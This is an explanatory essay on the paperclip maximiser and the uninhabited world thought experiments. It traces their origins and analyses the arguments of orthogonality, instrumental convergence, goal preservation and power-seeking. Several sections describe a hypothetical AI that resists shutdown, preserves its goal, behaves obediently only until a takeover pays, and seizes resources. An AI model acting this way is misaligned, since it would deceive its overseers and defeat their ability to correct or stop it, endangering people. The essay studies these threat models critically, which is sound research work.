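# The paperclip maximiser and the uninhabited world: what two thought experiments show about simple objectives

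## What are the paperclip maximiser and the uninhabited world, and where do they come from?

The paperclip maximiser and the uninhabited world are two thought experiments about processes that succeed completely and leave behind almost nothing that people value. In the first, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and then parts of space into facilities for making them. In the second, a society becomes immensely rich and technologically advanced but contains nobody who can feel anything or benefit from the wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first in 2003 and the second in 2004. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, has a rival claim to having originated the paperclip example.

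The paperclip story is about a single agent pursuing a goal. In the uninhabited world, as Bostrom first told it, there is no such agent, and competition that rewards only productivity leads to an empty world that nobody in the story aims for.

### The paperclips in Bostrom's 2003 paper

The published source is a six-page conference paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever at only one thing, and corporations, whose parts are not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

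Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice, first in a warning not to assume that artificial minds will have human motives. A superintelligence might have service to humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to rebel. It could equally have a sole goal that is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. The paperclips here stand for any possible goal, and the example doesn't yet involve anyone making a mistake.

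Paperclips return a few pages later, when Bostrom lists ways in which the builders of a superintelligence might fail to give it a philanthropic goal. The builders might design it to serve only themselves. Or a "well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. The machine then starts converting the Earth, followed by growing portions of space. Bostrom tells the whole story in one sentence, without saying what the mistake was, how long the conversion takes or what happens to the people.

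The next sentence, which has had much less attention, describes a subtler failure. Bostrom writes that the machine might bring about a world that people today would judge desirable but that is really a "false utopia", because it has irreversibly lost things that human beings need to flourish. This case is arguably more worrying, because people might approve a false utopia in advance, whereas anybody can see that a planet of paperclip factories is a failure. The uninhabited society that he described a year later fits the description well, since many people would want its great wealth and marvellous technology.

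The paper also gives a reason why such errors might be permanent. If an agent's top goal is X, and it can see that becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom offers this as reassurance that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately give up its friendliness. By the same reasoning, a paperclip machine will not deliberately give up its goal of making paperclips. He limits the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and says that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

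Despite the paperclip example, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care", because it could help with other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He also thought its makers would not have to write out everything they wanted in detail, since they could have the machine help them work out what they really meant.

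### The uninhabited society

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined a highly advanced society full of complex structures, some more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no beings that are conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called this an uninhabited society. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added the phrase most people know it by, "a Disneyland with no children".

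This society lacks what Bostrom called eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and do some things for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship. It also differs from the paperclip case in how power is held. Bostrom used the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which might be a government, an alliance or a machine. A national government comes close to that position within its own borders, but nobody currently holds it for the planet. A paperclip maximiser that has defeated every rival is a singleton, whereas the uninhabited society, in its first version, develops without one.

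### The vocabulary

Suppose the manager of a telephone help line wants callers to get their problems solved. She can't easily measure that, so she counts the calls each member of staff closes per hour and tells them to raise that number. The count is now their objective. In AI, an objective is whatever people build, train or tell a system to bring about, often expressed as a single number to maximise. The count is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager really wants. The mismatch between the count and what she and her callers value is called value misspecification. If staff discover that they can close many more calls by hanging up on difficult callers, the count rises and the service collapses. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

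A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A diner who likes soup better than salad, and salad better than nothing, might give them 3, 2 and 1. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by probability. Most people who need a coat stop looking when they find one that will do, but a maximiser never settles for an option if another has higher expected utility.

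For the paperclip case the utility function is easy to write out. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry, makes it proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. When different clips last for different times, that comes to a sum:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N

Here N is the number of paperclips that ever exist and tᵢ is the time in seconds for which the i-th one lasts. A clip that lasts an hour counts as much as sixty clips that last a minute each, and the billionth clip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long. Given a choice between a guaranteed million clip-seconds and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 200 million, the agent takes the gamble, because its expected value is two million. Yudkowsky notes that the idea still works for an agent with a limited ability to calculate, provided that among the actions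 it has evaluated it always prefers the one from which it expects the most paperclips.

People want paperclips too, but as an instrumental goal. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. People use paperclips to keep papers together, and stop using them when something better comes along. In February 2004, Keith Henson suggested on SL4, an email list Yudkowsky had founded, that a paperclip-making machine might notice this and move on to report covers or give up on paper altogether. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had treated paperclips as a means, but they are the imagined machine's final goal.

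Discussions of this machine often involve two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis, a claim about which minds are possible, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In a podcast conversation that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky allowed that people who became smarter might well come to value different things. He holds only that a paperclip maximiser would not. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A smuggler and an aid worker, for example, both want money, a reliable van and good health.

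The last pair of terms separates two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. Outer misalignment occurs when the objective given to a system does not capture what its designers want, as with the help line. Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system ends up pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on. For example, a driving instructor might praise a learner whenever she reaches the railway station. If every lesson happens to run along the tram tracks, she may learn to follow the tracks instead. The instructor praised the right thing, but in another town, where the tracks lead to the tram depot, the learner will confidently drive there rather than to the station.

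### Who thought of the paperclips first

For a long time Bostrom alone got the credit. When *Superintelligence* came out, Chen (2014) wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom had created the thought experiment. The discussion site LessWrong also has an entry called *Paperclip maximizer*, and its edit history shows the attribution changing. Editors first wrote that Bostrom had described the machine in 2003, then that it came out of conversations between him and Yudkowsky around that year, and finally that Yudkowsky had mentioned it first, on a mailing list.

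Yudkowsky posted the message, dated 11 March 2003, to Extropians, an email forum that technological optimists had started in 1991. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would disturb him less if they had any attractive qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not introduce the example or present it as new. In the same thread he cited AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a system that would be superhumanly effective, hostile and not sentient.

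Bostrom gave his paper at InterSymp 2003, a systems-research conference held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. Archived copies of his website show that the paper was not there on 29 July but was by 5 August. On the public record, Yudkowsky came first by nearly five months. But speakers usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003, possibly in late 2002, and the two may have been writing at the same time. Bostrom cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

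Yudkowsky believes he used the example even earlier. In the 2018 podcast he said of its origin, "As far as I know, it's me." In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message, which he remembered sending to Extropians or SL4. He recalled that it described an AI whose makers had lost control of its utility function, which was most easily satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody has publicly produced the message. One AI-assisted search of both archives reported no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But it dated SL4's earliest discussion of them to June 2004, missing Yudkowsky's reply to Henson from February 2004, so its failure to find an older message is weak evidence that none exists.

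The worry behind the example is older than the example itself, and Bostrom has the better claim to it. In March 1999 a correspondent named Billy Brown wrote that he could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that if the machine were even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead, unless somebody had taken care to make it ethical. Yudkowsky took a different view at the time. In another early exchange with Bostrom, he argued that people should program an AI to seek out correct moral answers, and that building in a particular set of values was a mistake. He had evidently changed his mind by the time he wrote about paperclips.

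Yudkowsky made the earliest dated mention that anyone has found, and Bostrom published the earliest known account in which the machine consumes the Earth. Nobody has settled which of them thought of it first, and they may have arrived at it separately. Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind from the one in Bostrom's paper.

### Older warnings

The moral about wishes is older than either man's work. In Ovid's version of the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets his wish, and can no longer eat or drink. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the lesson to machines in a 1960 article in *Science*. If people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples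 was a machine that learns to fight by playing war games and might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. The idea had already appeared in fiction. Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to guard people from harm meddle in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Midas could ask the god to remove his gift, but Wiener was worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to step in. The paperclip maximiser is the extreme case of a machine that people cannot interfere with.

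### Why a paperclip

Midas wanted gold and Wiener's generals wanted victory, but the paperclip maximiser has a deliberately odd goal. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current version of the LessWrong entry, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they carry little apparent danger or emotional weight. A story about a war machine invites the reader to blame whoever wanted the war, and one about a cancer cure starts an argument over how much a cure is worth. A story about paperclips has no villain and almost no benefit to weigh against the harm.

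Yudkowsky gave a further reason in the MIRI transcript. He wanted an object that would be worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". A future full of alien art or unfamiliar kinds of happiness might deserve respect even from people who did not understand it. He wanted to exclude that possibility, and a paperclip seems pointless however long one looks at it.

This choice has drawbacks. Yudkowsky described two common first reactions to the story. People who admire intelligence can believe in a very powerful machine but don't see why it would bother with paperclips. Those who think of computers as lifeless things that follow orders accept the paperclips but can't believe the machine would be so powerful. The example has also attracted jokes, such as LessWrong's writers naming the machine Clippy, after the animated assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. In one retelling, the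 AI running a paperclip factory takes over the universe. Yudkowsky complained that this version had been "distorted in being whispered on", since the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, where people would know better than to ask for paperclips. The 2003 paper has no factory, but Bostrom himself added one when he retold the story in *Superintelligence*.

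## Why would a machine that wants only paperclips destroy everything else?

Bostrom's 2003 paper moves in one sentence from a machine whose top goal is paperclips to a planet of paperclip factories. He and other writers filled in the reasoning later. Laid out in steps, it has five premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a machine could be extremely capable and still want nothing except paperclips.
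2. The machine is a maximiser. It ranks its possible actions by how many paperclips it expects from each, and by nothing else.
3. Gaining resources, staying in operation and keeping its goal unchanged all raise the number of paperclips it can expect.
4. The machine is powerful enough to secure these things even if people try to stop it.
5. People need the same matter and energy that the machine could use for paperclips.

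It follows that the machine takes the matter and energy, and people die. The argument does not require it to dislike anyone.

How much of the conclusion remains depends on which premise is false. If great intelligence always brought sensible goals, no such machine could exist, though it would still be true that one would be dangerous if it did. If the machine also cared about other things, it might want a great deal of steel and still leave people enough to live on. If gaining resources, surviving and keeping its goal made no difference to how many paperclips it produced, it would make paperclips from whatever wire people gave it and let them switch it off. If it were too weak to take what it wanted, it would have to buy its steel. If people and paperclips did not compete for the same materials, the machine could fill the asteroid belt with paperclips while life on Earth went on, as long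 as it did not see people as a threat.

### Why intelligence would not cure it

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) defends it in *The Superintelligent Will* using a deliberately narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Such skill can serve any end. For example, a chess program searches for the move most likely to win. If a programmer reverses its scoring, it searches just as thoroughly for the move most likely to lose.

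The thesis has a precursor in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could learn every fact about art and happiness and still have no reason to prefer them to paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that such a machine would use its intelligence to achieve its goals, not to conclude that they are pointless.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild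 ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and a machine's skill at planning determines how much it can do to the world.

Bostrom allows for small exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long. The thesis is also not a prediction about which goals a real machine is likely to have. Bostrom made a separate guess about engineering, that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values.

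Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), object that the argument relies on two different notions of intelligence. To escape human control, the machine must have general intelligence, the broad ability that people have. To keep wanting paperclips however intelligent it becomes, it must have only instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to achieve a goal without questioning the goal itself. General intelligence lets people ask whether a goal is worth having, and they sometimes give one up. We therefore can't assume that a machine with general intelligence would never question paperclips, or that a machine without it could outwit humanity.

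A defender can answer by using the instrumental notion throughout. Overpowering people would take forecasting, engineering and persuasion, which are all ways of finding means to ends. The machine might even reason very well about ethics, since knowing what people consider wrong helps predict what they will do. If it asked whether to keep its goal, its only standard for answering would be the expected number of paperclips.

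That answer shows that the premises do not contradict each other. But it assumes that a mind organised around a single standard could become good at everything else, which Bostrom's definition cannot establish. Human beings, the familiar example of general intelligence, have a jumble of competing drives. Müller and Cannon have found that the argument relies on a conjecture about how abilities fit together.

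### What a paperclip maximiser needs

Stephen Omohundro, an American AI researcher, made the classic case for the third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, he worked from microeconomic theory rather than guesses about machine psychology. Being destroyed would stop a machine from making further progress towards almost any goal, so a machine that pursues its goal rationally has a reason to stay in operation, even if its designers never gave it anything like a survival instinct.

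Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He points out that most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it every year because failing to would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want. His list of instrumental goals covers survival, an unchanged final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

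We can check this list against the paperclip machine's utility function, which adds up the seconds each paperclip lasts. More steel means more paperclips to count. Better technology gets more paperclips out of each tonne, and protection from rust makes each paperclip last longer. The machine's survival matters only because it makes and protects the paperclips. If a successor would do the job better, the machine would let itself be made into wire. Software can also copy itself, so Bostrom considers the survival of the goal more basic than that of any particular machine.

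How far an agent will go to achieve its goal depends partly on how long the goal lasts and how much it demands. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is often quoted as saying "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival helps a coffee-fetching machine only until the coffee arrives. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, imagines a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or stockpile resources would make the person wait longer. The paperclip goal has no end date and no number of paperclips that would complete it.

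A machine with such a goal would also have reason to expand into space. Bostrom argues that once it can build a probe that copies itself, it can settle a large part of the observable universe with one successful launch. He also considers an agent that cares less about the future than the present. This agent would keep launching probes too. Suppose it gives everything in the next century half the weight of everything in this one. A probe launched a hundred years from now then brings half the benefit, but the materials used to build it also count for half. If a probe is worth its materials today, it will still be worth them then.

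The machine would gain little from the matter in people's bodies. Eight billion people weigh about 400 billion kilograms in total, less than one ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and there is far more matter elsewhere. But the Earth is the nearest large supply of metal, and people cannot live without the planet. People are also the only thing nearby that might switch the machine off. *The Superintelligent Will* gives both reasons: the machine would want unlimited physical resources and would want to remove threats to itself and its goal.

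### Whether it would keep its goal

Bostrom expected the machine to keep its goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will* he allows for exceptions. If other agents could inspect its goals and would trade only with partners that truly valued keeping their promises, the machine might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than its likely usefulness justified.

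Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the general claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it does everything the goal requires before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

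In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall. On their account, she was not irrational at any time.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her choice will prevent it. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that the failure comes only after she has lost the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time. The critic thought the timing irrelevant, because a person is irrational about means if they neglect a necessary step, no matter when the failure comes.

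Other participants in the discussion distinguished two kinds of agent, and the distinction largely settles the matter for paperclips. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for two days. At the end of the first day, it can either keep its goal or switch to wanting cakes and bake ten of them on the second day.

| | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Score if it judges both days by its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
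| Score if it judges each day by the goal it has on that day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A machine that judges both today and tomorrow by its present goal has a clear reason to refuse a change of goal. A machine that judges each day by the goal it holds that day has no such reason, and would readily accept a goal that was very easy to satisfy. The paperclip maximiser is the first kind by definition, because its utility function counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, whatever goal the machine may have later. Bostrom's 2003 argument also assumes this when it says that an agent evaluates its options by "the goals held at that time".

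In the discussion, Southan claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and accepts that preserving one is often useful and that an AI might do so for other reasons. So the timing problem makes it hard to predict the behaviour of every possible rational agent from rationality alone, but it does little to help people who have to deal with a paperclip maximiser.

### Whether other goals lead the same way

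Nobody is going to build a paperclip maximiser, so the example matters only because of the wider claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The critics' most effective objections are to this claim.

Gallow begins with a distinction that people often miss. Having something may help an agent even if it wouldn't be rational for the agent to pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some defenders say that a superintelligence could get such things with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this reply already makes assumptions about the machine's desires.

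Gallow then tests the wider claim with decision theory. Take a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. List all the ways the world might turn out and give each a random number for how much Sia likes it. The numbers are independent of one another, and each is as likely to fall a certain distance above the average as the same distance below it. Now compare two acts, A and B, that make these outcomes more or less likely. The difference between their expected utilities is

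Z = c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + c_ND_N

where Dᵢ is the random value of outcome i and cᵢ is the probability of that outcome under A minus its probability under B. The c's add up to zero, so the average cancels out, and Z is exactly as likely to be positive as negative. Whatever A and B are, the chance that Sia prefers A is one half. If A is "seize the power station" and B is "leave it alone", her rationality by itself says nothing about which she will choose.

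Some biases do appear when there are more options, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose between two acts with certain results and a third that leads to any of four other outcomes with equal probability. The third act's value is the average of four random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single random number, so the third act is less likely to be the best. If the values follow a bell curve, it is best about 28% of the time, and each of the certain acts about 36%. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that leave more choices open later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

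Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a more worrying result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. For example, an agent at a fork in a corridor might have a choice of two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent will be switched off. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. Any four different rewards can be distributed among the four final rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the best room is on the right. An agent rewarded only for where it ends up therefore avoids being switched off in three-quarters of the arrangements.

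Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if one choice keeps open a copy of every option that another does, plus more, then an optimal policy will favour it for most ways of shuffling the rewards. Gallow's finding about later choices is similar, and the two accounts differ mainly in what they call it. Having more options is not the same as having more power over people, and an agent that flattened the Earth would close off many possible futures. The theorem also counts mathematically possible rewards, not how likely people are to choose them. It describes optimal policies, and a real system may fall well short of those.

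One reply to Gallow is that instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position for later, which a single choice between A and B leaves out. Gallow answered that the simple cases were meant to introduce the ideas, and that the paper later extends the results to sequences of decisions. I think a stronger reply starts with the randomness of Sia's desires. Because the numbers are independent, knowing how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much she likes one with a million and one. Few goals that a person would give a machine are so patternless. People want machines to make things, find things out or keep things safe, and extra resources usually help with all of these.

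The paperclip function is very simple. More paperclips are always better, so we can tell which outcomes it ranks highest without a theorem about random goals.

Sharadin (2024) raises a different objection to the wider claim. Arguments from instrumental convergence depend on an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that both available accounts weaken the alarming conclusion. This objection does not apply to the paperclip machine either, since an action promotes a maximiser's goal if it raises the expected number of paperclips. The wider claim is still open to the objection because it has to cover agents whose goals nobody has written down.

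### When it would act

A machine with the paperclip goal may behave well at first. While people are stronger, its best plan may be to work hard and obey them. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from this, because the good behaviour would last only as long as it produced more paperclips than bad behaviour would. He also says that expansion might not be worth the resources if the machine faced rivals of similar power or lacked efficient technology.

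With an unlimited goal, rebellion is worthwhile even when it is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose that obedience would certainly yield a trillion paperclips, while a takeover would yield 10³⁰ if it succeeded and none if it failed. The takeover has the higher expected value if its chance of success exceeds one in 10¹⁸. The machine might still wait if waiting improved its chances, but poor odds alone would not deter it.

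### Why a target of ten does not help

Asking for fewer paperclips is the obvious remedy, but it might not work. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that wants to make at least a million paperclips. He argues that it might well carry on after making the million, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. *The Superintelligent Will* has an earlier version of this example in which the target is 32.

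The arithmetic is easiest with ten. Let the utility be 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then simply the probability that ten exist. The machine makes its ten paperclips, counts them and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. It could have miscounted, or its camera could be faulty. Further checking would raise its confidence to 99.999%, and the gain is

0.99999 − 0.999 = 0.00099

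The gain from checking is tiny, but the machine's utility function gives zero value to the steel, electricity and land that the checking would use up. The machine will therefore build a new laboratory, or a continent of them, if the check requires it. Another round might raise its confidence to 99.99999%, for a gain of 0.0000099, which is still more than zero. The gains keep shrinking, but the machine has no other goal to weigh them against.

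Penalising the use of resources changes the result. If the machine loses 0.001 of utility for every tonne of steel it uses, it will not use more than 0.99 tonnes on the first check. The designers then have to think of everything whose use should be penalised, which is a large task.

The limited target makes the machine more cautious. Suppose seizing the materials for its check carries some risk that people will fight back and destroy the ten paperclips. The machine already has a 99.9% chance of success, so it will refuse any plan in which that risk is more than about one in a thousand. A machine with an unlimited target would accept a far lower chance of success, even with a trillion paperclips at stake. A limited target therefore offers some protection while people can still resist, but very little after that.

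### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

In a parallel case, usually credited to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the machine has a goal that many people would want it to pursue. Somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. To get more computing power, the AI turns the Earth into computers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and in its version the AI converts the whole solar system. The goal has a natural end, since one correct proof is enough, but the machine can do a great deal of harm before it reaches that end.

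The Riemann Hypothesis now has a proof, and finding it did not destroy the Earth. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

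This counts against reading Minsky's story as a forecast of what happens when people give a capable machine a very hard problem. Alpöge used Claude to work on the problem, but neither of them cared only about solving it. This matters because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, something that helps with one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals taken together. For example, a mathematician who wants a proof and also wants to stay out of prison has good reason not to take over the world's computers.

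The checking that followed the release shows the same difference. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how, over a day, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. The volunteers then declared full confidence and stopped. They could always have run another check on another computer, but they had other things to do. A machine whose only goal was to settle the hypothesis would have had nothing else to do, so any remaining doubt, however small, would have been a reason to continue.

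The proof does not refute the conditional argument, which concerns a powerful agent with one overriding goal. It was achieved without such an agent, so it cannot show what one would do. It does show that people can get an answer to a famously difficult question without creating one. The argument cannot establish how closely today's systems resemble single-minded maximisers, because that depends on how those systems behave.

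## How could a rich and busy world end up with nobody in it?

The paperclip maximiser ruins the world by pursuing a worthless goal. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how a world could gradually lose its conscious inhabitants without anyone having such a strange goal, through sensible choices that people make under pressure from their competitors.

Bostrom wrote the essay against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from simple cells to conscious minds and prosperous societies, so we can trust it to continue in a good direction. Bostrom answers that the progress so far may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every thousand planets before intelligent beings evolve. Those who evolve on the remaining planet will still see a history of unbroken progress, because nobody exists on the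 other planets to notice the failure. And even if progress was almost inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it could change. He describes two ways this could happen.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

In this scenario, people learn to copy a human mind onto a computer. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and reconstruct its neurons and their connections in software. This software, running on a powerful computer, is called an upload. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Researchers also learn to separate a mind into modules, such as the parts that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so more and more uploads adopt it.

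Uploads then begin to outsource mental tasks they used to do themselves. An upload might rent time on a specialist arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and make its personal decisions. Each step makes it more efficient. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do their own arithmetic to people who knit their own cardigans. Over time, these uploads lose out to competitors that outsource the work.

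The world may end up with no complete minds, only specialised modules and huge networks of them, even though no upload ever decides to stop being conscious. To explain why such a world might contain nobody, Bostrom compares the networks to a multinational company and the modules to a piece of brain. A multinational is complicated and gets a great deal done, but people generally assume that it feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. A surgeon who cuts out a piece of brain to stop a patient's seizures does not harm the piece. Bostrom does not object to silicon minds, provided they are conscious.

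All this assumes that splitting a mind into modules is more efficient than keeping it whole. Ronald Coase argued in 1937, about a similar choice, that a company does a job itself when arranging it through the market would cost more. Similarly, an arithmetic module might work well only with language and executive modules designed to fit it, in which case the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data from one head to another.

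### All-Work-And-No-Fun

Here minds stay conscious but lose everything they do for its own sake. Bostrom's list of such activities includes humour, love, games, art, dancing, food, friendship, parenting and sport. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and have children. In a future economy, the most successful worker might be one who does only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

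Most people in rich countries have time for hobbies because they earn more than they need to stay alive. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and two things currently limit population growth. People don't try to have as many children as they can. If they did, men would queue up to donate at sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature.

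Neither limit has to apply to software. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is already an adult. If even a few uploads want as many copies as possible, their numbers could double every few days, and no economy could grow that fast. Average income would fall until uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on. A guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever provided it, because every new copy could claim it too. With average income that low, an upload that spent a tenth of its time writing poetry might be unable to cover its costs.

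One hope is that play would survive because it would still be useful as a form of display. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy bird can grow a good one, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of health. Human art, parties and sport may partly work like this, by showing talent or wealth that others can't observe directly. If future minds also had to prove their quality, they might keep art and jokes, and perhaps consciousness too.

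Bostrom doubts it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which an upload that copies itself doesn't need. Some displays are also wasteful or harmful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth. His strongest objection is that there may be easier ways to prove one's quality. A bank deciding on a loan relies more on the applicant's accounts than on their watch. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, nobody would need to prove their intelligence through displays such as writing sonnets.

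Still, repetitive work might not feel like drudgery to the minds doing it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that competing digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either feeling could raise output, and competition would favour joy over fear only if joy raised output more.

### Losing without getting poorer

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious agents that have hobbies, might lose their resources to more efficient rivals until they died out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their rivals grew faster and came to own nearly everything.

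Some invented figures show how agents can lose this way without ever getting poorer. Suppose the eudaemonic agents start with 99 units of wealth and their rivals with one. Both groups earn 3% a year. The rivals reinvest all of it, but the eudaemonic agents spend a third of their earnings on concerts, holidays and children, so their wealth grows by only 2%. After t years, the rivals' wealth divided by that of the eudaemonic agents is

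(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)ᵗ

The groups are equally rich when (1.03/1.02)ᵗ = 99, which gives

t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471 years

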